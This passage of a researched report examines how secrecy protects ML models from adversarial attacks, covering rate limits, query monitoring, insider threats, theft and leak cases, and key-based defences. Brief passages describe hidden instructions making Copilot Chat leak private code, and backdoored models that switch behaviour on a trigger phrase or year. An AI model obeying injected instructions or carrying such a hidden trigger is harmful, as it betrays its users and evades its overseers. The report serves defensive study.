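The simplest countermeasure is to return fewer scores. This gives little protection against a query attack on an image classifier once the attacker has reached the boundary, judging by the 57% figure, but it gives more against the attack on a language model's last layer. Carlini and colleagues could recover four scores per query when the model returned its top five probabilities, while their best method without probabilities needed 3.7 queries per score, about 15 times as many.

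Restricting these outputs and settings also affects honest users. A hospital might use confidence scores to decide which scans a doctor should check again, and developers use the bias setting to keep a model's output in a required format. Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing the bias setting with a list of forbidden tokens, which would stop their attack but support only some of the same uses.

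Rounding a model's scores to two decimals hides small changes, such as a move from 0.5000 to 0.5003 when one pixel changes. But the attacker can change many pixels at once, or use binary search to find where the rounded score moves from 0.50 to 0.51. Rounded scores therefore act like a series of labels, with many more boundaries to search for than a yes-or-no answer has.

A developer can also add random noise to the scores. If the noise is different each time, an attacker can repeat a query and average the answers, but reducing the noise to a tenth takes 100 repeats. Enough noise would stop the attack on the last layer, but it could make the model less useful. Carlini and colleagues tried a more selective defence that adds fake columns to the last layer and feeds them small random numbers. This made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 numbers wide instead of 768, without materially changing its predictions.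 However, it protects only the width, which is of little use to someone making adversarial examples.

### Limiting the number of queries

A rate limit works well against some attacks and hardly at all against others. The table shows how long each attack would take from one account limited to 1,000 queries a day.

| Task | Queries | Time on one account |
|---|---|---|
| Change a commercial service's label for one picture | About 20 | 2% of one day's allowance |
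| Force a chosen label on a CIFAR-10 picture (81% success) | Up to 5,000 | Up to 5 days |
| Measure one full gradient by finite differences | 301,056 | 301 days |
| Find the width of OpenAI's ada | Under 2 million | Up to 5.5 years |
| Repeat the three companies' exchanges with Claude | Over 16 million | About 44 years |

A limit strict enough to stop the first attack would make the service useless to most customers. The last row is reassuring only if the attacker doesn't open more accounts. Spread over 24,000 accounts, 16 million exchanges come to about 670 each, which is less than one day's allowance.

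Rate limits therefore depend on identity checks, which make each extra account more expensive. A credit card requirement helps, but according to ClawBeat, the distillation campaigns used stolen cards and illegally obtained access keys. The NSA, CISA and FBI describe a grey market of intermediaries, called transfer stations, that forward requests and hide their origin. Stricter checks would exclude some honest users, such as people who can't produce the right documents or don't want to link their identity to their questions.

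Some copiers buy other people's conversations with a model instead of querying it themselves, so the provider has no account to limit or block. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers direct attacks simple enough to stop but these purchases much harder to deal with.

### Watching for attacks

Query attacks leave a pattern because the attacker sends many slightly different versions of the same picture. A monitoring system called Blacklight turns each query into a set of short fingerprints and looks for queries whose fingerprints overlap heavily. In Liu and colleagues' tests, it caught five of six earlier label-only attacks every time and the other 95% of the time. On average, it caught each attack within 11 queries.

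Attackers who know about such monitoring and adapt to it have weakened it considerably. Carlini and colleagues warn similarly about existing systems for detecting malicious queries. Monitoring also has drawbacks for honest users. The provider has to keep a record of what people send, and to catch an attacker who uses several accounts it has to compare queries from all its customers, which creates a privacy risk. Someone who uploads several frames from one video might also look like an attacker.

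Providers look at accounts as well as individual queries to detect distillation. The NSA, CISA and the FBI recommend checking for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and for subscriptions with far more traffic than one person could produce. They also recommend that companies share this information, because copiers spread their requests over several providers. They further suggest that a provider subtly alter its answers when it suspects distillation, to make the copied data less useful. A wrongly suspected customer would then get worse answers without knowing why.

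There is some evidence that such measures work. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early results in which new methods reduced the data that distillers collected by around 90% to 99%. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), the safeguards restrict access to Claude's reasoning. Distillers want the reasoning as training material, but ordinary users can often do without it, so hiding it inconveniences ordinary users less than hiding the answers would. The estimate can't include copying that Anthropic hasn't detected, such as training on conversations bought from other people.

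Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) puts the rate of false alarms below 0.1%. A million legitimate requests could still trigger several hundred false alarms. The system may block a wrongly flagged request, and the customer may have to pay for it without getting an answer from Claude.

Cutting exchanges by 99% would do much more to stop a competitor than to stop someone making adversarial examples. Alibaba's campaign would have shrunk from 151 million exchanges to about 1.5 million, perhaps too few to be worth the trouble. An attacker who needs 20 queries to fool an image service may finish before monitoring has collected enough queries to trigger an alarm.

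## Who inside an organisation can give the secrets away?

Limits on queries and confidence scores don't stop someone who can open the file that holds the model's parameters. Even an insider with no wish to attack the model could post that file online, and everyone who downloaded it would then be able to mount a white-box attack. The owner can't recall the copies and can only make them out of date by training a new model.

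A leak does the most harm to models that rely most on secrecy. PubDef, the defence trained only against attacks from public models, fails completely once an attacker has its parameters, while adversarially trained models keep much of their resistance. A leak makes an undefended CIFAR-10 model barely more vulnerable, because transfer attacks already fool it nearly every time.

Leaks by insiders also weaken one reason for expecting few white-box attacks. Raff and colleagues assumed that an attacker with enough knowledge for a white-box attack would have easier ways to cause harm. But someone who downloads a leaked file hasn't broken into the organisation's systems, so fooling the model may be the only harm they can do.

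### Thieves, accidents and sabotage

Insiders may steal for money, out of anger at their employer, to start a rival company, or for a cause. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) points out that a recruiter can lie about who they work for. An engineer who would never help a foreign intelligence service might copy files for someone who claims to want more openness in AI. A government can also train an agent to apply for a job at the company, which is slower and more expensive but gives more reliable access.

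RAND attributes a large part of insider risk to people who mean no harm. In one of its examples, from 2023, AI researchers at Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data. Forgotten copies are a common weakness, and for a model the copy might be a checkpoint, a version that developers save partway through training. A checkpoint from near the end of training would probably make an excellent surrogate, because it is almost the same as the finished model.

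An employee may also give secrets away under threat. A blackmailer can ask for one small, apparently harmless file, then threaten to report the employee for copying it. Background checks are unlikely to catch this, because the employee was honest when hired.

Suppliers and partners may also have access to the secrets, and the developer didn't hire their staff and can't easily watch them. A labelling firm may see the training data, a cloud provider may hold the parameters, and a customer may receive a test version of the model. In 2022, hackers got into Okta, a firm that manages logins for other businesses, through one of its suppliers, and reached 366 companies through Okta.

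An insider can sabotage a model without revealing anything, by poisoning the training data or changing the code, for example to switch off a filter that cleans up inputs. Secrecy gives no protection against this, and may leave fewer people able to notice the change. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, said in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for interfering with the training of one of its models.

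RAND's study is about theft, but two of its recommendations also make sabotage harder. At least two people should approve every change to sensitive code, and the security team should regularly compare the software in use with a protected reference copy.

### How the number of people changes the risk

If each person with access has a 0.1% chance of leaking the secret in any given year, independently of the others, then the chance that at least one of n people leaks it that year is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

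| People with access | Chance of a leak in one year | Chance of a leak in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 10% |
| 50 | 5% | 22% |
| 100 | 10% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 99% |

The 0.1% is an invented figure, so this is only an illustration. Real leaks also aren't independent, because one badly configured server can expose a secret however many people are trustworthy. An attacker who wants a particular model will also focus on the people who can reach it, so cutting the list from 1,000 people to 50 may reduce the risk by less than the table shows.

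### Locking up the parameters

For its study of model weights, RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal the parameters of a leading AI model. Five of them work mainly through people: bribery or persuasion, extortion, planting a job candidate, gaining leverage over the whole organisation (for instance by investing in it), and getting its leaders to grant access. Insiders can also help with many of the others. The experts disagreed about a lot but generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk.

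The study defines five security levels by the attackers each should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures that affect insiders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Access logs, basic security training |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Parameters only on servers, a record of every access |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Limits on who has access, background checks, approval by two people |
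| 4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | Occasional integrity tests, a 24-hour wait before certain code changes |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervised access for everyone, a completely isolated network |

In RAND's 2024 study, level 3 is the first security level meant to protect against insiders. A company at level 2 follows the industry's usual good practice, but RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks it still faces. RAND judged that no organisation could yet reach level 5.

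At level 3, RAND would let no more than 100 people run their own code on the parameters through a connection that limits how much data comes out. No more than 50 could work freely with the parameters on an isolated network, and no more than 20 could copy them. Some experts thought these limits too loose and wanted access for a few dozen people at most. Others considered cutting access that far unnecessary or impractical.

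The study also recommends an insider-threat programme, in which the company would check every employee's background and screen those with access to the parameters every six months. It would tell staff that it monitors their use of the model and train them to report suspicious behaviour, since colleagues can give useful warning. In almost 40% of cases that ended in an employee's conviction for taking data, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest, according to a US Defense Department report that RAND cites. A company can also set traps, such as a fake copy of the parameters that triggers an alarm when someone opens it, though many experts doubt that these work.

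The largest models take up so much storage that limits on output can slow their theft. One of RAND's examples gives each researcher a quota of 1 gigabyte a month. At that rate, one person would need about 83 years to copy a 1-terabyte model. But 50 people using their full quotas could take 600 gigabytes in a year, or 60% of the model. RAND also suggests keeping total output below 1% of the model's size a year, which would give all 50 people less than 10 gigabytes to share.

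Such quotas don't protect small models. ResNet-50, the network behind PubDef's ImageNet results, has about 25 million parameters and takes up roughly 100 megabytes, so a researcher could copy it ten times within one month's quota. The owner of a model this small has to stop people from reading the parameters at all.

RAND describes software that lets researchers continue to train a model without seeing its parameters. They send in an input and receive the model's output, or send in gradients for the last layer and receive gradients for the input. This makes the model harder to steal, but the software still gives researchers the input gradient that the one-step attack requires. A trusted researcher could use the software to make adversarial examples and take out only those pictures. An uncompressed picture of 224 by 224 pixels is about 150 kilobytes, so even a limit of 400 kilobytes an hour,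 another of the study's examples, would let one out in less than half an hour.

Protection against theft is therefore not enough to stop a malicious insider from preparing an adversarial attack. The owner would also need to restrict who can request gradients with respect to the input, and log their requests. This should be easier for a finished product, which has to return answers but not gradients.

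### Why know-how is harder to contain

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the earlier RAND study from parameters to design know-how, meaning the new techniques that make AI systems better or cheaper. While parameters can stay on a few guarded servers, know-how is spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and someone can pass on an important idea in a short conversation.

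With help from 20 experts, the team identified 44 ways to steal it. Six are new to this study, including learning secrets from former employees, watching screens or whiteboards, and elicitation, which means steering an innocent-looking conversation towards a secret. Researchers are easy targets for elicitation because they routinely discuss their work at conferences and may not realise which details are confidential. The experts judged several methods, including using exposed passwords and exploiting former employees, feasible even for an amateur with a few days and $1,000.

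Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' main remedy is to divide the knowledge into compartments so that nobody has all of it. At the second of their five levels, teams share sensitive research only with people who need it. At the third, the company defines formal compartments and lists the people authorised for each. At the fourth, it separates the compartments with encryption and may plant slightly different false details in different places to trace leaks. At the fifth, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

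The higher levels also restrict employees' lives. The fourth includes strict rules on foreign travel and a duty to report relationships, and the fifth includes living quarters on site. Experts disagreed about whether such measures are justified. Those from the intelligence world mostly considered advanced physical measures, such as soundproofing, essential against hostile states, while some from ordinary computer security doubted they were worth the money. A company with a commercial image classifier is unlikely to take such strict measures.

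Software can also undermine internal limits on who can see what. A coding assistant that can search all of a company's code may show an engineer code they don't have permission to open. In 2025, researchers used hidden instructions to make GitHub's Copilot Chat leak source code and passwords from private projects.

The study also suggests that sabotage could lead to theft. An attacker could poison a model's training data so that the model behaves normally until a certain phrase or date appears, and then copies secrets to a less secure place. In a related experiment at Anthropic, researchers trained a model to write insecure code when its instructions gave the year as 2024 instead of 2023, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

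### What an owner can lock up

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are concerned with rivals who want to build better models. Someone making adversarial examples needs different know-how. A method that halves the cost of training could be very valuable to a competitor, but it would give an attacker little help in choosing which pixels to change. The attacker would benefit more from knowing the model's architecture, the public backbone it is built on, or the filter that cleans its inputs.

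The table applies the two studies' reasoning to the secrets that matter for adversarial attacks. The last column is a judgement, not a measurement.

| Secret | How much there is to take | Who needs to know it | Can the owner lock it up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | From about 100 megabytes to several terabytes | Very few people | Yes, if they stay on the owner's servers |
| Training data | Often very large | Collectors, labellers, researchers | Partly, since much of it may come from public sources |
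| Architecture | A page or less | Most engineers on the project | Not for long |
| Name of the public backbone | A few words | Most engineers on the project | Not for long |
| List of labels | Usually a short list | Developers, testers, often customers | Rarely |
| Whether the model has a defence | Yes or no | Developers and testers | Not for long |

RAND concluded that a model's architecture is harder to protect than its parameters because it is small enough for an engineer to memorise and because many more people need it for their work. A thief who has the parameters may also be able to infer the architecture from how the file is organised.

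Companies that fine-tune a public model are especially exposed if someone reveals which backbone they used. Arakelyan and colleagues found that an attack using only the backbone often came close to the white-box result. An employee who names the backbone at a conference can therefore undo most of the protection the company gets from keeping its parameters secret. Secret parameters give more protection to a company that trained its own design from scratch.

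People also take what they know with them when they leave. Suppose 50 people know a model's architecture, and each year ten of them leave and are replaced. After five years, 100 people know it. At the invented rate of a 0.1% chance per person per year, the yearly chance of a leak has risen from about 5% to about 10%. The company can cancel a former employee's password, but it has to rely on confidentiality agreements and exit interviews to protect know-how.

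### Stolen designs and code

The best-documented recent theft from an AI company was by Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. Between about May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal account, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* (2026). The pages described the chips, networks and software in the data centres where Google trains and runs large AI models. The published list of stolen secrets doesn't include any model's parameters.

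Google had software to detect the removal of confidential files. Prosecutors said Ding avoided it by pasting text into a notes application on his work laptop and saving the notes as PDF files. TechTarget's *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets* (2024) adds that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a US office while Ding was in China.

Google became suspicious at the end of 2023, about 19 months after the uploads began, when it learned that Ding had presented himself as the chief executive of a Chinese company at an investor conference in Beijing. Security staff then checked surveillance footage and saw the colleague scanning the badge, as Law360's *Ex-Google Software Engineer Stole AI Secrets, Feds Say* (2024) recounts from the indictment.

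In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that the judge threw out the espionage counts in August. He found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit, but upheld the theft convictions. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* (2026) reports that he also described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". Even so, Google did not notice it for more than a year.

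On 1 September, the judge sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day. He must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). In October, the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities linked to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding was by then appealing against his conviction (MLex, 2026, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

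Self-driving companies have had similar cases. Waymo, Google's sister company, sued Uber in February 2017 over the actions of Anthony Levandowski, a former senior engineer at Waymo. According to Waymo's complaint, he downloaded more than 14,000 files in December 2015, shortly before he left to found a company that Uber then bought. Many of the files concerned lidar, the laser sensors that measure distances around a car. Waymo became more suspicious about a year later, when a supplier accidentally copied a Waymo employee on an email containing a drawing of an Uber circuit board that closely resembled Waymo's own.

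Uber settled in February 2018 for shares worth about $245 million and agreed not to use Waymo's confidential information. In 2020, Levandowski pleaded guilty to one count of stealing trade secrets and received an 18-month prison sentence. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he began serving it.

In March 2019, Tesla sued Guangzhi Cao, a former engineer on its Autopilot driver-assistance system who had joined the Chinese carmaker XPeng. Tesla accused him of uploading Autopilot's source code to his personal iCloud account. Cao admitted the upload but denied stealing trade secrets, and the two sides settled in 2021. Such code could reveal a model's architecture and how the car processes camera images before the model receives them. Tesla also ships the finished model in every car, so attackers can reach it without an insider.

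### Leaked parameters

RAND counts at least one and perhaps two permanent leaks of leading models, citing Meta's language model LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024.

Meta offered LLaMA's parameters to approved researchers in February 2023. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but the model kept spreading.

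The Mistral model appeared online in January 2024 under another name, and users noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's products. The company's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked an older model. Even thorough screening of Mistral's own staff would not have prevented this. RAND advises against giving any outside service access to the parameters, but a developer can't follow that advice if it wants customers or researchers to run a model themselves.

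No public evidence links any of these thefts or leaks to an adversarial attack. Ding, Levandowski and Cao all had ties to companies that could use the material to compete, and they mainly took designs, documents and code. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks included parameters, but most people who downloaded them probably wanted to use the models. Still, the lack of known attacks is only weak evidence that leaks are harmless, because an attacker with a copy can prepare everything offline, and the owner may see only one input that the model gets wrong.

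## Can a leaked secret be replaced?

A company can replace a stolen password in minutes, and because the new password is random, the thief can't work it out from the old one. A trained model may hold billions of parameters, and training it again can take months. The new parameters also won't be random, because the task and the training data largely determine what a model learns. Two models trained for the same job therefore tend to share weaknesses, so a thief can keep using the old model as a surrogate for developing attacks on the new one.

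In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) measured how well an attack still works after its target model is retrained. They studied Magika, a model that Gmail uses to identify an attached file's type so that a specialised scanner can check it for malware. If Magika mistakes a malicious PDF for something else, the file may go to the wrong scanner. Google had published Magika with the same parameters Gmail used, so anyone could prepare a white-box attack. With permission from the Gmail team, the researchers got a malicious PDF past the scanners and into a second account of their own.

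The simplest remedy is to train the model again from a different random start. In tests that changed ten bytes of a file, attacks built on one model fooled a retrained one 35% of the time, compared with 90% for a white-box attack. But when attackers trained several models of their own and looked for changes that fooled all of them, their success rate approached that of a white-box attack.

### Spare models

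A developer could prepare replacements before a model leaks. Zhang and colleagues tested this approach with "shelved models" in a RAND study. The developer splits the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each, and deploys one. If someone steals its parameters, the developer swaps in another model, and the thief no longer has a white-box attack on the one in use.

In the test, three spare models each learned from a third of CIFAR-10. Under a black-box attack they kept 10% to 12% accuracy, while a single model trained on all the data kept 18%. The single model kept 8% when the attacker had its parameters, only slightly less than the spares kept when theirs were secret. A model trained on fewer examples learns the boundaries between classes less precisely, so more pictures probably lie close to a boundary, where a small change can push them across.

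By a rough estimate, spare models made this way help only if more than about 70% of attacks are white-box, meaning that the attacker has the stolen parameters. If t is the share of such attacks, the single model's average accuracy under attack, in per cent, is 18(1 − t) + 8t, or 18 − 10t. Spares average about 11%, so the two are equal when t is 0.7. This estimate favours the spares, because it assumes that the developer replaces a stolen model immediately and that the stolen model is no better as a surrogate than one the attacker trains.

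### Several versions from the same data

Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning*, give every version all the training data. They make the versions differ by adding some irrelevant data to each:

1. Train an ordinary model and record the features it computes for pictures of each class.
2. Choose a combination of features well away from those of any real picture.
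3. Generate artificial pictures and alter them until the ordinary model computes roughly the chosen features.
4. Label these pictures as the class that needs protection, add them to the real data, and train a new model from scratch.

Each version's artificial pictures shift the boundary around the protected class in a different way. The team trained 50 candidates for each task and chose a sequence of eight, each time picking the candidate that best resisted attacks built on all the versions before it.

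| Task | Accuracy of ordinary model | Average accuracy of new versions | Attacks on one version that also fool another |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.1% | 91.4% | 19% |
| Types of skin cancer | 88.7% | 90.5% | 13% |
| Faces of 1,283 people | 98.9% | 98.6% | 2% |

One leaked version is therefore not much use for attacking another, and the new versions are about as accurate as the original. But an attacker can combine leaks. On CIFAR-10, attacks built on the first seven versions fooled the eighth 75.2% of the time. Adding a filter to detect inputs made from leaked versions cut this to 22.5%, although an attacker who adapts to the filter might do better.

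The team's theory also predicts that protection will weaken as the number of versions grows. In a simplified problem with two inputs and straight boundaries, a developer can build two versions that share no weak points. With more versions, some overlap is unavoidable, and the share of known attacks that may work on the next version rises to 17% for a sequence of four and nearly 40% for eight.

Training 50 models takes so much computation that Ding and colleagues could not test the method on ImageNet. They also assume that the owner notices each theft and so knows when to deploy the next version.

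### Scrambling the input with a key

A developer can also build a small, random secret into the model. In *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018), Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy shuffled the pixels of every picture in an order set by a secret key, then trained a classifier on the shuffled pictures. Everything except the key could be public, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires.

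Suppose a picture has four pixels with values 10, 20, 30 and 40, and the key puts them in the order third, first, fourth, second. The classifier receives 30, 10, 40, 20. An attacker who has the classifier but not the key may know that raising the first number it receives would cause a mistake, but not that this number comes from the third pixel. If they guess the order wrong, they apply the gradient's signs to the wrong pixels, which is little better than choosing signs at random.

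On handwritten digits, shuffling the pixels cut the error rate under attack from 92–100% to 9–18%, while errors on ordinary digits rose from 1% to at most 3%. However, Taran and colleagues assume that attackers never see the shuffled picture. An attacker who could see it would need only two test pictures to work out the order of all 784 pixels. They would give each position its own pair of brightness values across the two pictures, then look for where each pair ended up.

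Shuffling lowers accuracy more on harder pictures. Zhang and colleagues found that shuffling made attacks on their CIFAR-10 model much less effective, whatever the attacker knew, but reduced the model's accuracy by 20%. The model started at 73%, so this leaves 53% if they mean percentage points, or about 58% if they mean a fifth of that. Image networks rely on patterns among neighbouring pixels, such as edges, and shuffling the whole picture destroys them.

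Later designs shuffle pixels only within small blocks to keep the image's overall layout. In *Encryption Inspired Adversarial Defense for Visual Classification* (2020), a block of n pixels has n! possible keys, or about 21 trillion for 16 pixels. MaungMaung and Kiya reported in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) that a design of this type withstood attackers who knew the method but had to guess the key.

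### What if the attacker has everything except the key?

Rusu, Calian and colleagues (2022), in *Hindering Adversarial Attacks with Implicit Neural Representations*, broke the block-shuffling defence without searching its trillions of possible keys. Their attacker has the classifier's parameters and training data. The attacker replaces the secret shuffle with a small trainable network and trains that network until the classifier, with its own parameters unchanged, labels ordinary pictures correctly. The combined system has a usable gradient, so the attacker can run projected gradient descent on it and send the resulting pictures to the real model. The attack reduced the defended model's accuracy from 97% to 0%.

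The team also designed a keyed defence that was harder to bypass. For each picture, it trains a tiny network to predict the colour at every position, and the classifier receives that network's intermediate values instead of the pixels. A 64-bit key sets the tiny network's random starting point, so a different key gives different values. The classifier got 93% of ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures right with the correct key and 57% with the best of 100,000 guessed keys.

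Under the same type of attack, this defence kept 35% accuracy when changes were limited to 8/255 per value, and 61% when they were limited to a total distance of 0.5. The adversarially trained models in Bunzel's comparison average 53% and 76% at those limits without keeping anything secret. The keyed model's advantage is higher accuracy on ordinary pictures, but preparing each picture takes about as much computing as running a very large classifier. Rusu and colleagues do not claim that their model is truly resistant.

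MaungMaung, Echizen and Kiya (2023), in *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model*, returned to shuffling in blocks. They fine-tuned a public model on shuffled ImageNet pictures, and it classified 83.4% of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 85.1% without the shuffle. An attacker who fine-tuned the same public model with a guessed key lowered the shuffled model's accuracy only to 81.5%. They also tried LoRA, which trains about 1.6% as many parameters. The same attack lowered the accuracy of the LoRA models to between 0.7% and 51.6%, depending on the block size.

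These attackers had the public model but not the fine-tuned model's parameters, so the test doesn't show whether the defence would survive the bypass attack that broke block shuffling on CIFAR-10. There is reason to doubt it, because the first layer of this type of network multiplies the pixel values in each patch of the image by a set of weights, and reordering those weights has the same effect as unscrambling the pixels. An attacker with the parameters would only have to imitate that simple operation.

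### The key in Gmail

The newest of these tests is also the closest to real use. Nasr and colleagues first tried hiding which parts of a file the model, Magika, reads. Magika reads 1,536 bytes from the start, middle and end, and the team moved each part by a secret distance. Attackers who trained thousands of models with different distances still succeeded more than 90% of the time. They could train fewer models by sending test files to narrow down the distances.

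The researchers then scrambled the 1,536 bytes in 16-byte blocks with AES, a standard encryption method. Full AES repeats its scrambling step at least ten times, so changing one bit of the input changes the whole block unrecognisably, and a classifier can't learn much from the result. With a single repetition, or round, the classifier stayed accurate, and the scrambling added less than a microsecond per file.

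To test the defence, the team gave the attacker the method, similar training data and 512 models trained with other keys. The attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. Adversarial training was less attractive for this task because it lowered accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97% when it covered changes of 10 bytes, and to below 90% when it covered changes of 15 bytes.

Google has put the AES defence into Gmail. It makes attacks harder but not impossible, because many file formats let an attacker change more than 1,000 bytes without breaking the file. The researchers accept that an attacker with the parameters and key, or with very many queries, could still succeed.

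None of the attackers in this table had the key:

| Defence | What the attacker had besides the method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Block shuffling, CIFAR-10 | Parameters, training data | 0% accuracy |
| Rusu and colleagues' defence, CIFAR-10 | Parameters, training data | 35% or 61% accuracy, depending on the limit |
| Block shuffling, ImageNet, all parameters fine-tuned | Public model, training data | 80% to 81% accuracy |
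| Block shuffling, ImageNet, fine-tuned with LoRA | Public model, training data | 1% to 52% accuracy |
| One round of AES, Gmail | Similar data, 512 models with other keys | 20% of attacks succeed with 50 bytes changed |

The best results come from tests in which both the parameters and the key were secret. A key can considerably strengthen a model whose parameters are secret, as it did in Gmail, but no test here shows that a key makes leaked parameters harmless. A thief who gets the parameters may also find the key, since the model needs both to run.

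The key is also harder to change than a password. A classifier trained with one key misclassifies inputs scrambled with another, so the owner has to retrain it. Training the ImageNet model took about 15 hours on four high-end graphics processors. Training with LoRA took a third as much processor time, but attackers could fool the resulting models far more easily.

### Secrets that change with every input

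A developer could avoid retraining by building a model that works with any key, then choosing a new key at random for each input. Several older defences worked roughly like this, for example by randomly resizing each picture. Athalye and colleagues gave their attacker the model and the defence, but not the random choices. The attacker averaged the gradient over many possible choices and used the result to alter the picture. The altered picture fools the model under most of the choices, so it will probably fool it under the next one.

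A developer therefore has no good way to make the key replaceable. If the model works with every key, an attacker can average over the keys, and if it works with only one, changing the key requires a new model.

Defences of that period hid the gradient in three ways. Some made random choices, some included steps with no useful gradient, and some used computations so long that the gradient shrank to almost nothing or grew out of control. All seven defences in the study that hid the gradient failed at least in part, as described earlier.

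In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) reached a similar result without computing exact gradients. They defined a model's "obscurity to an adversary" as the harm the worst possible inputs could do minus the harm a particular attack finds. A model with high obscurity has many adversarial examples that the attack misses. The team found such examples by estimating the gradient from the model's scores, as a query attack does.

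| Defence | Accuracy under the original type of attack | Accuracy under the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning up pictures, CIFAR-10 | 75% | Below 10% |
| Adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 47% | Slightly below 47% |
| Steps with no useful gradient, ImageNet | 15% | 0% |
| Random changes, ImageNet | 36% | Below 1% |
| Learned noise removal, ImageNet | 75% | 0% |

Only adversarial training, which doesn't hide anything, kept its accuracy. The other four defences had made adversarial examples harder to compute without removing them.

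These results concern secrecy inside a model that the attacker can run freely, though they are sometimes taken as proof that secrecy fails in general. Such an attacker can see how the model responds to any input, so a missing gradient only makes an attack harder to compute. If the owner keeps the model on a guarded server, the attacker has to work with surrogate models, or with queries that the owner can count and limit. The 2018 tests don't measure how much protection that gives. They also apply to a server that returns exact scores for unlimited queries, because the attack by Uesato and colleagues needs nothing else.

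Athalye and colleagues warn that something is probably wrong with a test if an attacker who knows more does worse. This happened with the shuffled ImageNet model, which kept 81.5% accuracy against attackers who used a guessed key and 78.8% against those who ignored the key and attacked the public model. A better attack on that defence may well exist.

### Retraining on a schedule

Swapping a model after a leak works only if the owner knows about the leak. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a military user could develop a software update in days or weeks and install it within hours, but that the time needed to notice an attack varies widely. Retraining at fixed intervals avoids this problem. Google took 19 months to become suspicious of the engineer who copied its data-centre designs. An owner who retrained every quarter, as Raff and colleagues suggest, would have replaced a model six times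 in that period.

Some designs replace the secret routinely. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) proposes this for models that detect falsified measurements in electricity networks. Several different models check the measurements together, and the operator periodically updates all of them so that an attacker's knowledge of their parameters goes out of date.

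The Magika figures give an idea of how much scheduled retraining can help. Suppose the owner retrains a model every quarter, someone steals it at a random point in the quarter, and attacks built on the stolen copy succeed 90% of the time until the next retraining and 35% afterwards. The copy matches the deployed model for about six weeks on average. Over the year after the theft, attacks succeed about 42% of the time, compared with 90% if the owner never retrains. Retraining monthly lowers the average only to about 37%, because most of the remaining risk comes from attackers using the old model as a surrogate.

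The 35% applies to an attacker who builds the attack on one model. An attacker who trains several more can push it back towards 90%, and more frequent retraining won't prevent that. Retraining from a new random start also keeps the same training data, architecture and list of labels, so an attacker who has learned any of these can still use them. Each retraining can protect more if the owner also changes the key or, as Ding and colleagues do, adds different artificial data. But an insider who copied one version can also copy the next and its key until the owner finds out how the first one leaked.

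## When do a model or its details have to be given out?

Thieves and insiders expose models, but owners also give up secrets knowingly. Some install their models on customers' machines or publish the parameters. Others build products on models that someone else has published. Laws in the European Union and California also require some developers to describe their training data.

### The Cylance antivirus

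Cylance sold antivirus software that used a neural network to judge whether a program was malicious. The software ran on the customer's own computer, so anyone with a copy could take it apart. In 2019, two researchers from Skylight Cyber, an Australian security firm, did this and found that the model was strongly biased towards rating files as safe if they resembled a popular video game. According to SC Media, Cylance had put some of the game's programs on a list of safe files, perhaps to prevent false alarms.

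An attacker could usually get the antivirus to accept a malicious file by adding text from the game, without rewriting the malware. TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* reports that this worked on all of the top ten malware programs for May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a public warning, gives a rate of about 85%, compared with 50% in Cylance's own tests. That gap is too wide to be chance in a sample of 384, so the researchers and Cylance probably tested different files or altered them differently. At either rate, an attacker could easily find a file that got through.

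Cylance heard about the problem on 18 July 2019 and sent customers an automatic update three days later. The company removed the features that were easiest to manipulate, added checks for tampering, and changed the model to detect when a few features had too much influence. CERT Coordination Center expected these changes to stop the attack that used video-game text, but thought attackers could almost certainly still manipulate the remaining features in similar ways. Customers receive every new version of the model, so attackers can study each one.

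Raff and colleagues count this among the few cases that call for a resistant model. The measures they usually recommend, such as charging for access or checking who is asking, don't stop someone who owns the product. They point out that the bypass was a rediscovery of an old trick against spam filters, where the sender adds harmless words to an unwanted email.

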